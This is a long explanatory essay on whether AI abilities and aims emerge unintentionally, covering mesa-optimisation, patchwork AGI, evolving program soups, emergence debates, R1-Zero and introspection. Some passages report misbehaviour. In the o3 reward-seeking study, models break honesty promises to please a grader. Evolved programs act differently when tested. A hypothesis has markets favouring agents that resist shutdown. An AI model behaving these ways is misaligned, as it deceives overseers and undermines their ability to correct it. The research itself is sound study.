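| Mazes in training (*N*) | Bits per maze with habits only (*x* = 0) | Bits per maze with search only (*x* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

With fewer than 100 mazes, training favours a robot that relies on habits. With more than 100, it favours one that plans, even though planning was not the aim. The figures here are invented, but the formula is from Hubinger and colleagues, with a simple assumption filled in about the resources required. They call it a toy model, and its main simplification is that no habit helps in more than one maze. Real tasks overlap, so habits are more useful than the table suggests.

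The robot may also learn a goal that nobody chose. If every exit in training has a red door, a robot that looks for doors and a robot that looks for red things get the same rewards. The company finds out which it has only when it puts the robot in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door. A robot with the wrong goal would plan a good route to the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who can decide not to have children.

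Besides variety, a preference for short programs favours a planner. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for solving mazes, so even training on a single maze might produce the general method. The network also needs enough capacity to hold a search procedure, and it helps if it can store intermediate results. Penalising slow answers works against a planner, because searching takes time. Finally, Yudkowsky's problem with the eye also applies within a single network. Training has to be able to reach the planner by small improvements, and half a search procedure may be useless.

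One condition on the list applies especially well to language models. People often pursue goals, so a system that predicts what they do or write may have to represent goals and plans, and it could then use the same mechanisms to make its own plans. Later reasoning systems can also write down intermediate steps and read them back, which gives them some of the storage that a search needs. A model that considers a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean is at least doing something similar to a search.

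It is hard to show that a network contains a real optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no general and precise definition of one existed and that researchers could not see well enough inside networks to check. They offered theoretical reasons instead of examples, and expected such optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Their argument makes it plausible that sufficiently varied training could produce a planner as an unintended by-product, but it gives little indication of how often this will happen. It also applies only where somebody runs the training, so it does not support the idea that a mind could arise spontaneously.

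### Patchwork AGI

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid unwanted planners by building many narrow services, as Drexler proposed. Each service might stay simple, but the collection could still become generally capable without anyone intending it.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think AGI might first appear this way. Their example is a financial report that no agent in a group can write alone. Agent A takes the request and has agent B search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to find trends, and agent A combines the results. A patchwork AGI could organize work like this for almost any task.

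Cost encourages specialisation. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Developers also surround models with software for a particular field, which makes them better at that field and sometimes worse at others. This produces many agents with different strengths. Tomašev and colleagues compare them to traders in a market, who each act on their own information while prices coordinate them.

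The agents also have to find and understand one another, and shared protocols help with this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange requests and results. Without such standards, a programmer has to build each connection separately. That work is a transaction cost, a cost of making an exchange on top of the price of the thing exchanged. While transaction costs are high, agents make few connections and general ability is unlikely to develop. If standards bring these costs close to zero, agents could form many connections very quickly. A better orchestrator, the program that divides up tasks and chooses which agents do them, could have a similarly rapid effect.

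People might not notice a patchwork AGI emerging. A company can test a single large model before releasing it, but a patchwork has no release date and no single owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents manage and look for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of data. Checking whether a network can do what its members can't would be laborious, because someone would have to try each task on each agent separately, and the agents might belong to hundreds of companies. The network could also include people. If it set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

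The main obstacle is that errors accumulate. Suppose each handoff between agents succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the job. The financial report has four handoffs (A to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A), so it succeeds 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. A job with 20 handoffs succeeds 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. To get 90% of 20-handoff jobs right, the agents would need about 99.5% reliability at every handoff.

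Checking work greatly reduces failures. If a checker catches nine errors in ten, never rejects good work, and gives the agent one more try, the failure rate per handoff falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and 20 handoffs succeed about 86% of the time. Human organisations also rely on checking. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that many agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. But a checker built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same mistakes.

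The theory also assumes that the individual agents are not general. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to being general, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since, and people already argue about whether GPT-6 Astra is enough on its own. A patchwork now looks less likely to be the first general AI than to help several very capable models do more than any one of them could.

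Whether a patchwork would be a thinking entity is a separate question. Tomašev and colleagues draw on work by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argue that groups such as corporations can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of their members. A tightly organised group of agents might qualify as a thinking entity in the same way, but a loose market probably would not, since it can allocate work very well without having aims of its own.

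### Societies of thought and islands of expertise

Two papers from March 2026 argue that human intelligence is already something like a patchwork, which makes the idea seem less strange. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that large advances in intelligence have come from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, but the system still worked. The three authors expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people and even more agents forming something closer to a city than to a single mind. They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of this.

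Their experimental evidence concerns single models. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often work through hard problems in a kind of internal debate, using different points of view to question and correct their reasoning, though developers had not trained them to do this. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the debating increased, and when they encouraged it, accuracy improved.

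This is good evidence that training can create by-products, because it produced something that was not rewarded. It is weaker evidence that reasoning has to be social, since the models had already been trained on huge numbers of human arguments and may have reused a format from them that happened to work. We can also infer little from it about networks of separate agents, because one training signal shaped all the "voices" in each model, and nothing comparable shapes a crowd of agents from different companies.

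Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that most human expertise is a huge collection of specialised abilities. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems, and that a huge collection of specialised calculators would therefore not be intelligent. In one classic experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 found the matching solution of aiming weak rays from many directions. In another version, where the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone found it.

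Human expertise is narrow too. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess, but drew 3–3 with him a month later when both used computers. Kilov concludes that if people count as intelligent, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should also count as generally intelligent.

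Kilov may be right about what counts as general intelligence, but human experts can take up new fields and his islands cannot. A radiologist who is hopeless at law can still study it, whereas a module for reading scans can only read scans. An archipelago would also need some way of deciding which island should handle a problem, and a really new problem might belong to none of them. Kilov's argument lowers the standard that an archipelago has to meet, but it does not explain how the islands would come to work together without somebody organising them.

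### The global brain

The idea that a communications network could become a mind is much older than AI agents. The palaeontologist and priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote in the 1940s that humanity was growing together into a single layer of thought around the planet, and Peter Russell popularised the term "global brain" in the early 1980s. The World Wide Web made the comparison more specific, with web pages as neurons, links as synapses, and information spreading along the links as activity spreads through a brain.

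The likeness is real but shows very little, because connecting many units is not enough to produce thought. Before training, a language model already has all its units and connections, often many billions of them, but it produces gibberish. Training changes only the strengths of those connections, and afterward the model can write an essay.

A network is unlikely to become intelligent by luck, because it has so many possible settings. A network with only 1,000 connections, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰¹. If only a tiny proportion of them do anything clever, a network whose settings arise for unrelated reasons will almost certainly miss them. A process that gets even a little information from each trial can narrow the choice step by step. Without such a process, adding connections makes success even less likely, because the number of useless settings grows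 too.

The internet undergoes some selection, but mostly for things other than intelligence. Engineers keep the equipment that delivers data quickly and without changing it, which is nearly the opposite of what a neuron does with its inputs. The logic of learned optimisation suggests that this pressure would produce better ways of delivering data. Search engines and recommendation systems learn from what people click on and have become good at predicting clicks, but they are trained systems attached to the network, each with its own narrow score.

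Some supporters of the global brain theory recognized that the Web would need a way to learn. In 1996 Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would adjust the Web's links according to how people used them. Users' behavior would then provide a training signal. This makes the theory more plausible, but the intelligence would arise much less spontaneously, because someone would have to write and install the algorithms.

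Another defence is to count the users as part of the global brain, as Vinge did. A network of several billion people can solve problems that no individual can, but those people could already think before they connected, so the network coordinates minds instead of creating one. If AI agents replace some of the people, the global brain becomes a patchwork, with the same need for reliable handoffs and a way to keep what works.

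### Natural selection or breeding?

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI systems already has the ingredients of evolution. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully the variants spread, none of which requires genes. Developers produce many different AIs, base new ones on old ones, and make more copies of those that do well. Hendrycks expected companies and armies to give AIs more and more freedom in order to keep up with their rivals. The AIs that spread most would then tend to be those that looked after their own interests, if necessary by deceiving people.

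In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think the selection of AI systems is closer to the way people bred friendly dogs from wolves than to natural selection. Markets can breed for docility in this way when bad behaviour is obvious, but they work more like natural selection when it is hidden. If a million customers each buy the cheapest agent that gets the job done, none of them may want an agent that resists being switched off, but their choices will favour such agents if they finish slightly more jobs. If the resistance causes visible trouble, the same customers will stop buying them.

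Breeders can get traits they didn't select for. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness alone, some of their descendants also had floppy ears and patchy coats. Hendrycks could accept that people still choose the traits they want and reply that other traits can appear along with them.

Copying is the easy part of the unsupervised reproduction that Boudry and Friederich have in mind. Evans and colleagues note that agents can already split into two versions and give each other subtasks, but they normally do so on a computer that somebody pays for and can turn off. To reproduce without human supervision, a population of agents would have to control its own resources, as Tracy and Laurin imagined, and keep them when people tried to take them back.

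Such a population would not have to repeat the evolutionary history that Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ operations, because its first members would be trained models that could already reason and plan. Selection would have much less to add to their intelligence than to their aims, and even a fairly short period of competition could favour agents that tried to keep existing.

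## Experiments on programs and networks that develop unprogrammed abilities

Since about 1990, researchers have run small experiments in unsupervised competition, using short programs in place of animals. More recently, others have looked inside trained networks for abilities and aims that nobody intended. The two kinds of experiment address different parts of the question. Evolving programs can arise with very little human guidance but remain simple, and trained networks, which can do a great deal, depend on people to train them.

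### Programs that copy themselves and compete

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, put a single program of 80 instructions into it. The program could only find its own beginning and end, reserve an empty block of memory and copy itself there. Each copy got its own share of processor time. When the memory was about 80% full, the system started deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Random bit flips made the programs vary, and Ray gave them no task.

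Within a few million instructions, programs appeared in Tierra that could not copy themselves without help. Tierra's programs mark their parts with short patterns, and one kind of dependent program arose when a single flipped bit changed the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the one that marks a program's end. The altered program measured its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. They survived as parasites by running their neighbours' copying routines, since Tierra lets programs run each other's code but not overwrite it.

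Programs with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and a parasite with 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, the code reset the parasite's processor so that it copied those programs instead of the parasite. The University of Delaware's magazine Messenger reported that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original. Ray told the magazine he had had no idea all these types would appear.

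Nobody designed or trained these programs to be parasites, so Tierra shows that competition can produce new behaviour without a goal. But Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, and he designed a machine language that could tolerate mutations. He thought ordinary machine code couldn't evolve much, because almost any random change breaks it. Competition in Tierra also rewarded only reproduction, and a program could often reproduce faster by becoming shorter or by using a neighbour's code, neither of which requires anything like general intelligence.

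Avida, a later system, added tasks for programs to perform. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not perform any logic functions. Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions, and more for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Performing it multiplied a program's processor time by 32. The only logic instruction available was "not and", which a program had to use at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU.

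EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, although these populations tried more variants on average (about 21 million each, compared with 12 million). There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the original length alone, so blind search had almost no chance. The simpler functions were useful steps, but no particular one was necessary. When Lenski and colleagues withheld the reward for one or two of them, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

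Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at step 111, in a program of 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them eliminated EQU. The mutation just before it had disabled a simpler function and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. When they undid that mutation, EQU disappeared.

These results support Yudkowsky's premise about the eye, that selection can build a system of interdependent parts only if the earlier parts are useful for other reasons. They also show that nobody has to plan the parts. However, the researchers rewarded EQU, so the Avida experiment is closer to training for an ability than to producing one as a by-product.

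Another Avida experiment did produce a by-product. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes programs that evolved a way to count their steps, although the researchers had not set a problem that called for measuring distance. They described the result as "a complete surprise". The programs could already reproduce when the experiment began, so the experiment does not show how evolution could start in a computer where nobody has installed it.

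### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, instead of a hand-written ancestor. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands, which moved a pointer, changed a byte, copied a byte or repeated a loop. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in half. A program could therefore rewrite itself or its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so.

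In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. They did so about as often when the researchers turned off random mutations. In another 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds each, they took over just three times, so few of the successful longer runs could have started with a working copier by luck. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that programs mostly became self-copiers by modifying themselves and one another.

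Members of the same team later cast doubt on that explanation. The original experiment could detect copiers only once they had spread, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that could recognise a single copier. They compared the soup with randomly generated programs that did not interact.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
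| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so it can set the two copying pointers to matching positions in the two programs. With that adjustment, random sampling needed about one-fiftieth as many programs as the soup. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing about one byte in a hundred per round, in case making a completely new program each time was an unfair advantage. That method still needed only about a million programs.

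Interaction still mattered, because a copier cannot spread if programs never meet. Interaction also did better than random bytes when nobody had adjusted the mixture. But the first copier did not have to be built up gradually from many parts. A chance of one in 29 million is slightly lower than the chance of getting three particular bytes right, about one in 17 million, so a copier is much easier to reach than EQU, let alone a mind.

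Self-copying programs are harder to form in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. When they planted a copier in the soup, it often took over quickly, but none arose from random code, even after billions of executions. They suspected that length was a large part of the reason.

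They did find self-copiers in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the Intel 8080, which suggests that ordinary machine code is better suited to such experiments than Ray feared. But they ran the Z80 code in a tiny emulated memory that redirected any out-of-range address to one inside it. On an ordinary computer, trying to reach such an address would usually crash the program.

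In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave random 32-byte Z80 programs a task besides copying themselves. Each program belonged to one of 32 groups, and each group had its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers on three test inputs was about two to three times as likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

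Self-copying and calculation evolved together. The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers used a more compact instruction that left space for calculations. When programs were paired only within their own groups, none solved anything harder than a first-degree polynomial such as 3*x* + 2. Allowing 5% of pairings to be with any program in the population let solutions to easy tasks become starting points for harder ones.

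Some programs came to behave differently when the system was testing them. Cicala and colleagues had penalised programs that took many steps to solve their task. One storage location held the input during a test, usually a nonzero number, and held zero at other times. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked this location and stopped early only during tests. Nobody had written or wanted this behaviour, but the penalty made it useful.

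Among the experiments on evolving programs, the 2024 soup experiment comes closest to a spontaneous origin, because it began with random code and had no goal. But the ability that arose was copying, and it arose in a world people had built, where programs constantly overwrote one another. The 2026 experiment went beyond copying by adding rewards, which made it more like training. It solved even more of the hard tasks when the researchers also built in copying, so leaving reproduction to chance did not help with problem-solving.

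All of these programs are very far from general intelligence. The most advanced ones in Cicala and colleagues' experiments calculated sixth-degree polynomials. Ray's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions, a tiny fraction of the 10⁴¹ operations that Cotra estimated for repeating evolution. More computing might not be enough, since *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems stop becoming more complex after a while.

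### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Trained networks have gone much further, and for a few years researchers argued about how their abilities arise. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They typically gave a model a few worked examples and asked it to do another. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

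In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is marked correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

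| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on individual tokens improves from 50% to 80%, its score on whole answers hardly moves. The score then rises from 11% to 60% as token accuracy goes from 80% to 95%. A graph of whole-answer scores therefore looks like a sudden breakthrough, even though token accuracy improves steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that smoother measures often follow a predictable curve as models grow.

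This explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at several points during training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored them by ordinary accuracy and by two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. All three scores began to improve only when the model's average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. The paper therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by that error instead of the model's size.

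A network's structure can also create a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) found that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve an artificial retrieval problem at a given difficulty. A network with too few layers fails under any scoring method. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small language models. Schaeffer and his colleagues had allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

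*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose view of intelligence Kilov disputes, sets a stricter standard. In the science of complex systems, a property is emergent if a simpler, higher-level description can replace a detailed one. For instance, we can describe a gas well by its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position of every molecule. To call an ability emergent in this sense, researchers would have to show that the network had organised itself in a way that makes such a description possible. A sudden rise in a test score is not enough. This standard answers much of Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "emergence", because it gives people who use the word something definite to demonstrate.

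Whether an ability arrived suddenly, however, matters little to the question of origin. If developers trained a model to predict text and it learned to translate, translation was a by-product whether it improved overnight or over a year. The dispute matters more for predicting by-products. Developers who check only whether whole answers are correct may think a model is far from an ability that it is about to acquire.

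### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a test of whether a model could learn to reason without examples of reasoning written to train it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code for programming problems, but no one graded the steps in between.

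The training method compares a model's answers with one another. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and four are right. Each right answer gets 1 point and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The adjusted score of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average)/standard deviation,

where *r*ᵢ is its points. Right answers get about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes every token in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely. If answers that include a check are right more often than answers that don't, the model will check more often, although the reward never mentions checking.

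As training went on, R1-Zero wrote much longer solutions, went back over its steps and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. In one well-known example, a version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started evaluating its solution again.

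R1-Zero also developed reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. To fix these problems in the finished R1 model, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then added a reward for using one language consistently.

Two facts make the result less surprising. First, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, notes that DeepSeek rewarded the model for its final answers and also for putting its reasoning in a marked section before them. The company therefore asked for reasoning without saying how to do it. Second, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that, before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's base model already produced passages in which it questioned and corrected its work.

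Liu and colleagues also found that answers grew longer partly because the training method divided each answer's score by its length. A penalty of 0.58 spread over 1,000 tokens lowers each token's probability only a tenth as much as the same penalty spread over 100. Training therefore discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones, so greater length was not always a sign of more careful thought.

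Reinforcement learning thus seems to have strengthened an ability to self-check that the base model already had. That ability was still a by-product, because the base model had learned to predict text, some of it by people who noticed their own mistakes, and nobody had trained it specifically to check its answers. DeepSeek then deliberately trained it to reason better, and it self-checked more, although DeepSeek had not specified that method. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that a by-product of one stage of training can contribute to an ability that developers deliberately train for in the next.

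### Tests of introspection

A model that writes "let me check that" may only be imitating people who write such things. The same may be true when a model describes its own thoughts, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state and then asking the model about it.

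Lindsey first recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside the network. He then added that pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The text of the conversation contained no clue to the concept, so if the model reported an injection and named the concept, it had to be getting the information from its own internal activity.

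Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials, and that less advanced models did much worse. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability had "emerged without training". He was most interested that the model could notice an injected concept at all, since it had to do this before it could mention the concept.

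In another of his tests, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to use that word. The model usually said that the word was an accident. When the researchers also added the word's pattern to the network's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier internal state, not only on how well the word fitted the text.

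In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on large models with public weights. Those models could also detect that something unusual had happened, but they often could not reliably identify the concept involved. This suggests a simpler ability than reading one's own thoughts. A network may have a general signal for disturbance, much as a person can feel that something is wrong with a sentence without knowing what it is.

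So limited introspection seems to be a real but unreliable by-product. Its presence leaves open whether the models have experiences. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reported that Anthropic had no results showing that Claude was becoming self-aware, and that Lindsey avoided that term.

### Aims that training spreads

Aims that arise as by-products are harder to detect than abilities that do. A model that aims to do what its developers intended and a model that aims for a high score will behave identically as long as the scoring matches what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores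 its work.

The researchers, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, gave two copies of the same model false beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Any difference in the copies' behaviour showed how much each followed the grader.

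They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

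To check whether the late version had just become more responsive to documents of any kind, Højmark and colleagues used beliefs about programming style, such as whether the grader and the users preferred single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the models followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, so training had increased the grader's influence in particular.

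Sometimes the reason was explicit in the models' output. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should ignore the request and satisfy the grader. A separate experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

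These o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product that OpenAI released. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and a model may follow the grader on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The method also cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

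Even so, this is some of the best evidence for by-product aims. OpenAI wanted a model that was good at mathematics and programming, and nobody there chose concern for the grader as a goal. The model also partly meets List's test for an agent, because attributing to it a belief about the grader and a desire to satisfy the grader predicts what it will do when that belief changes. But the tendency appears only in some settings, which is much less than a settled purpose that a machine pursues everywhere.

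A mathematical argument may explain why training would spread such a tendency. Suppose a company trains a model on a million problems. If there are ten types of problem, a trick that works for only one type can earn a reward about 100,000 times. If there are a thousand types, it can earn one only about 1,000 times. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every type, so it can earn a reward a million times in both cases. More varied training therefore favors this general strategy over the specialized tricks.

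The general strategy may be very rare at first, and training can reinforce it only when the model happens to try it. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified model of reinforcement learning in which, however unlikely reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety makes it dominate by the end. It is still a hypothesis that real training behaves the same way.

One objection is that honestly trying to do each task well is also a general strategy, so variety in the tasks should favour it just as much. When the grader is accurate, both strategies earn the same rewards, and the argument gives no reason to expect reward-seeking instead of honest effort. But a model that aims at the grader's judgement will score higher than one that aims at the real task when the grader makes mistakes, and variety would give reward-seeking more opportunities to gain that advantage.

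This makes reward-seeking harder to correct than the mistaken goals in simpler examples. If a company's robot has learned to look for red objects instead of doors, the company can add mazes with blue doors, and the robot will start to lose rewards. Adding more kinds of problem does not expose a reward-seeking model in the same way, because the model can work out what each new grader rewards. Developers would need a grader that reliably told the two kinds of model apart, but a model that recognised the test could still give the answer that would be rewarded.

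## What large computer networks and groups of AI agents have done

Experiments with evolving programs take place in small simulated worlds, whereas the internet has run for decades on billions of machines. Nobody has trained the internet as a whole to be intelligent, so it is the largest test so far of whether a mind can appear spontaneously. Nobody has detected a thinking entity in it, although nobody designed it as a test and there is no second internet to compare it with.

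### The internet as a test case

By number of parts alone, the internet overtook the human brain long ago. In a Wired interview that Carvalho (2014) posted to a mailing list, the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that the internet contained at least 10¹⁹ transistors, about 10,000 times his figure for the synapses, or connections between neurons, in a human brain. Science Focus' *Could the internet become conscious?* credits Koch with the idea that having enough connections may be all consciousness requires, but in the interview he said that the comparison with the brain depended on how integrated the internet was.

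The evidence that would reveal a mind in the internet depends on the kind of mind. An internet with general ability would solve problems that none of its users or programs were working on. An internet with aims would have to pass List's test, meaning that treating it as an agent would explain something that engineering did not. Rerouting traffic around a broken cable would not pass, although it looks purposeful, because routers follow published rules and engineers can predict what they will do. It would be much stranger if the network kept acquiring capacity, or undid changes to its settings, and nobody could find the person or program responsible. Engineers watch traffic for faults and attacks, so they would probably notice an entity that used a lot of the network for its own purposes.

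Experience is harder to detect. Sejnowski, in *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, asks how we would know if the internet became aware of itself, when we do not know whether some animals are conscious in the way we are. Tononi and Koch (2015) propose using integrated information theory to calculate whether a system is conscious from how its parts affect one another, rather than testing its behaviour. The calculation becomes unmanageable even for fairly small systems, so nobody can carry it out for the internet. A blog post, *Is Consciousness Universal?* (2014), argues that the theory seems incomplete if it ascribes consciousness to the internet, which shows "zero evidence of it". But this is a strong objection only if a conscious internet would behave differently from an unconscious one, and the theory doesn't predict that it would.

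The strength of this absence as evidence therefore depends on how likely people were to notice a thinking internet. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that the internet has become a thinking entity. If people had a 90% chance of noticing it, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The absence is good evidence against an internet that pursues large aims of its own, but very weak evidence against one that has experiences and does not act on them.

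The fact that no mind has appeared on the internet so far is also weak evidence about the future. If a noticeable mind had had an 8% chance of appearing each year since the Web opened to the public in 1991, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 35 years. The early years should also count for less, because the network was much smaller. A better reason to expect no mind there is that no process trains the internet as a whole.

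### Has malicious software evolved by itself?

Computer viruses are the best candidates for unsupervised evolution on the internet. They copy themselves without permission, and antivirus software deletes the ones it recognises. To evolve, they would also need to vary in ways that their copies inherit.

In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami looked for that variation in malware. Attackers had created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as the researchers knew, people had engineered all of them. Many viruses rewrote their own code as they spread, but only to look different to a scanner. Their behaviour stayed the same, so a defence that recognised it would catch every version. The researchers concluded that malware that evolved new functions by itself had "yet to appear".

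Accidental mutations have helped some computer viruses survive. Random damage to one copy of a virus called CIH changed a part it didn't need, and most scanners then missed it. An error in Microsoft Word produced thousands of corrupted variants of viruses that lived in documents, and some could still copy themselves. In other cases, a virus infected a worm, a program that spreads across networks by itself, and the two then spread together. These are examples of variation and selection in the wild, but nothing suggests that the changes added up to a new ability.

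One reason is that ordinary machine code breaks easily, as Ray had thought when he designed Tierra. Iliopoulos and colleagues reported that evolution works best when between 10% and 40% of mutations do no harm, whereas the code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program. If a new function needs three random changes in a row that each leave the program working, that happens about once in 64 attempts when a quarter of changes are harmless, but about once in 8 million when one in 200 is. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought malware could get around this by borrowing whole pieces of working code, but somebody would first have to deliberately write a virus that did so, even if its later evolution was unsupervised.

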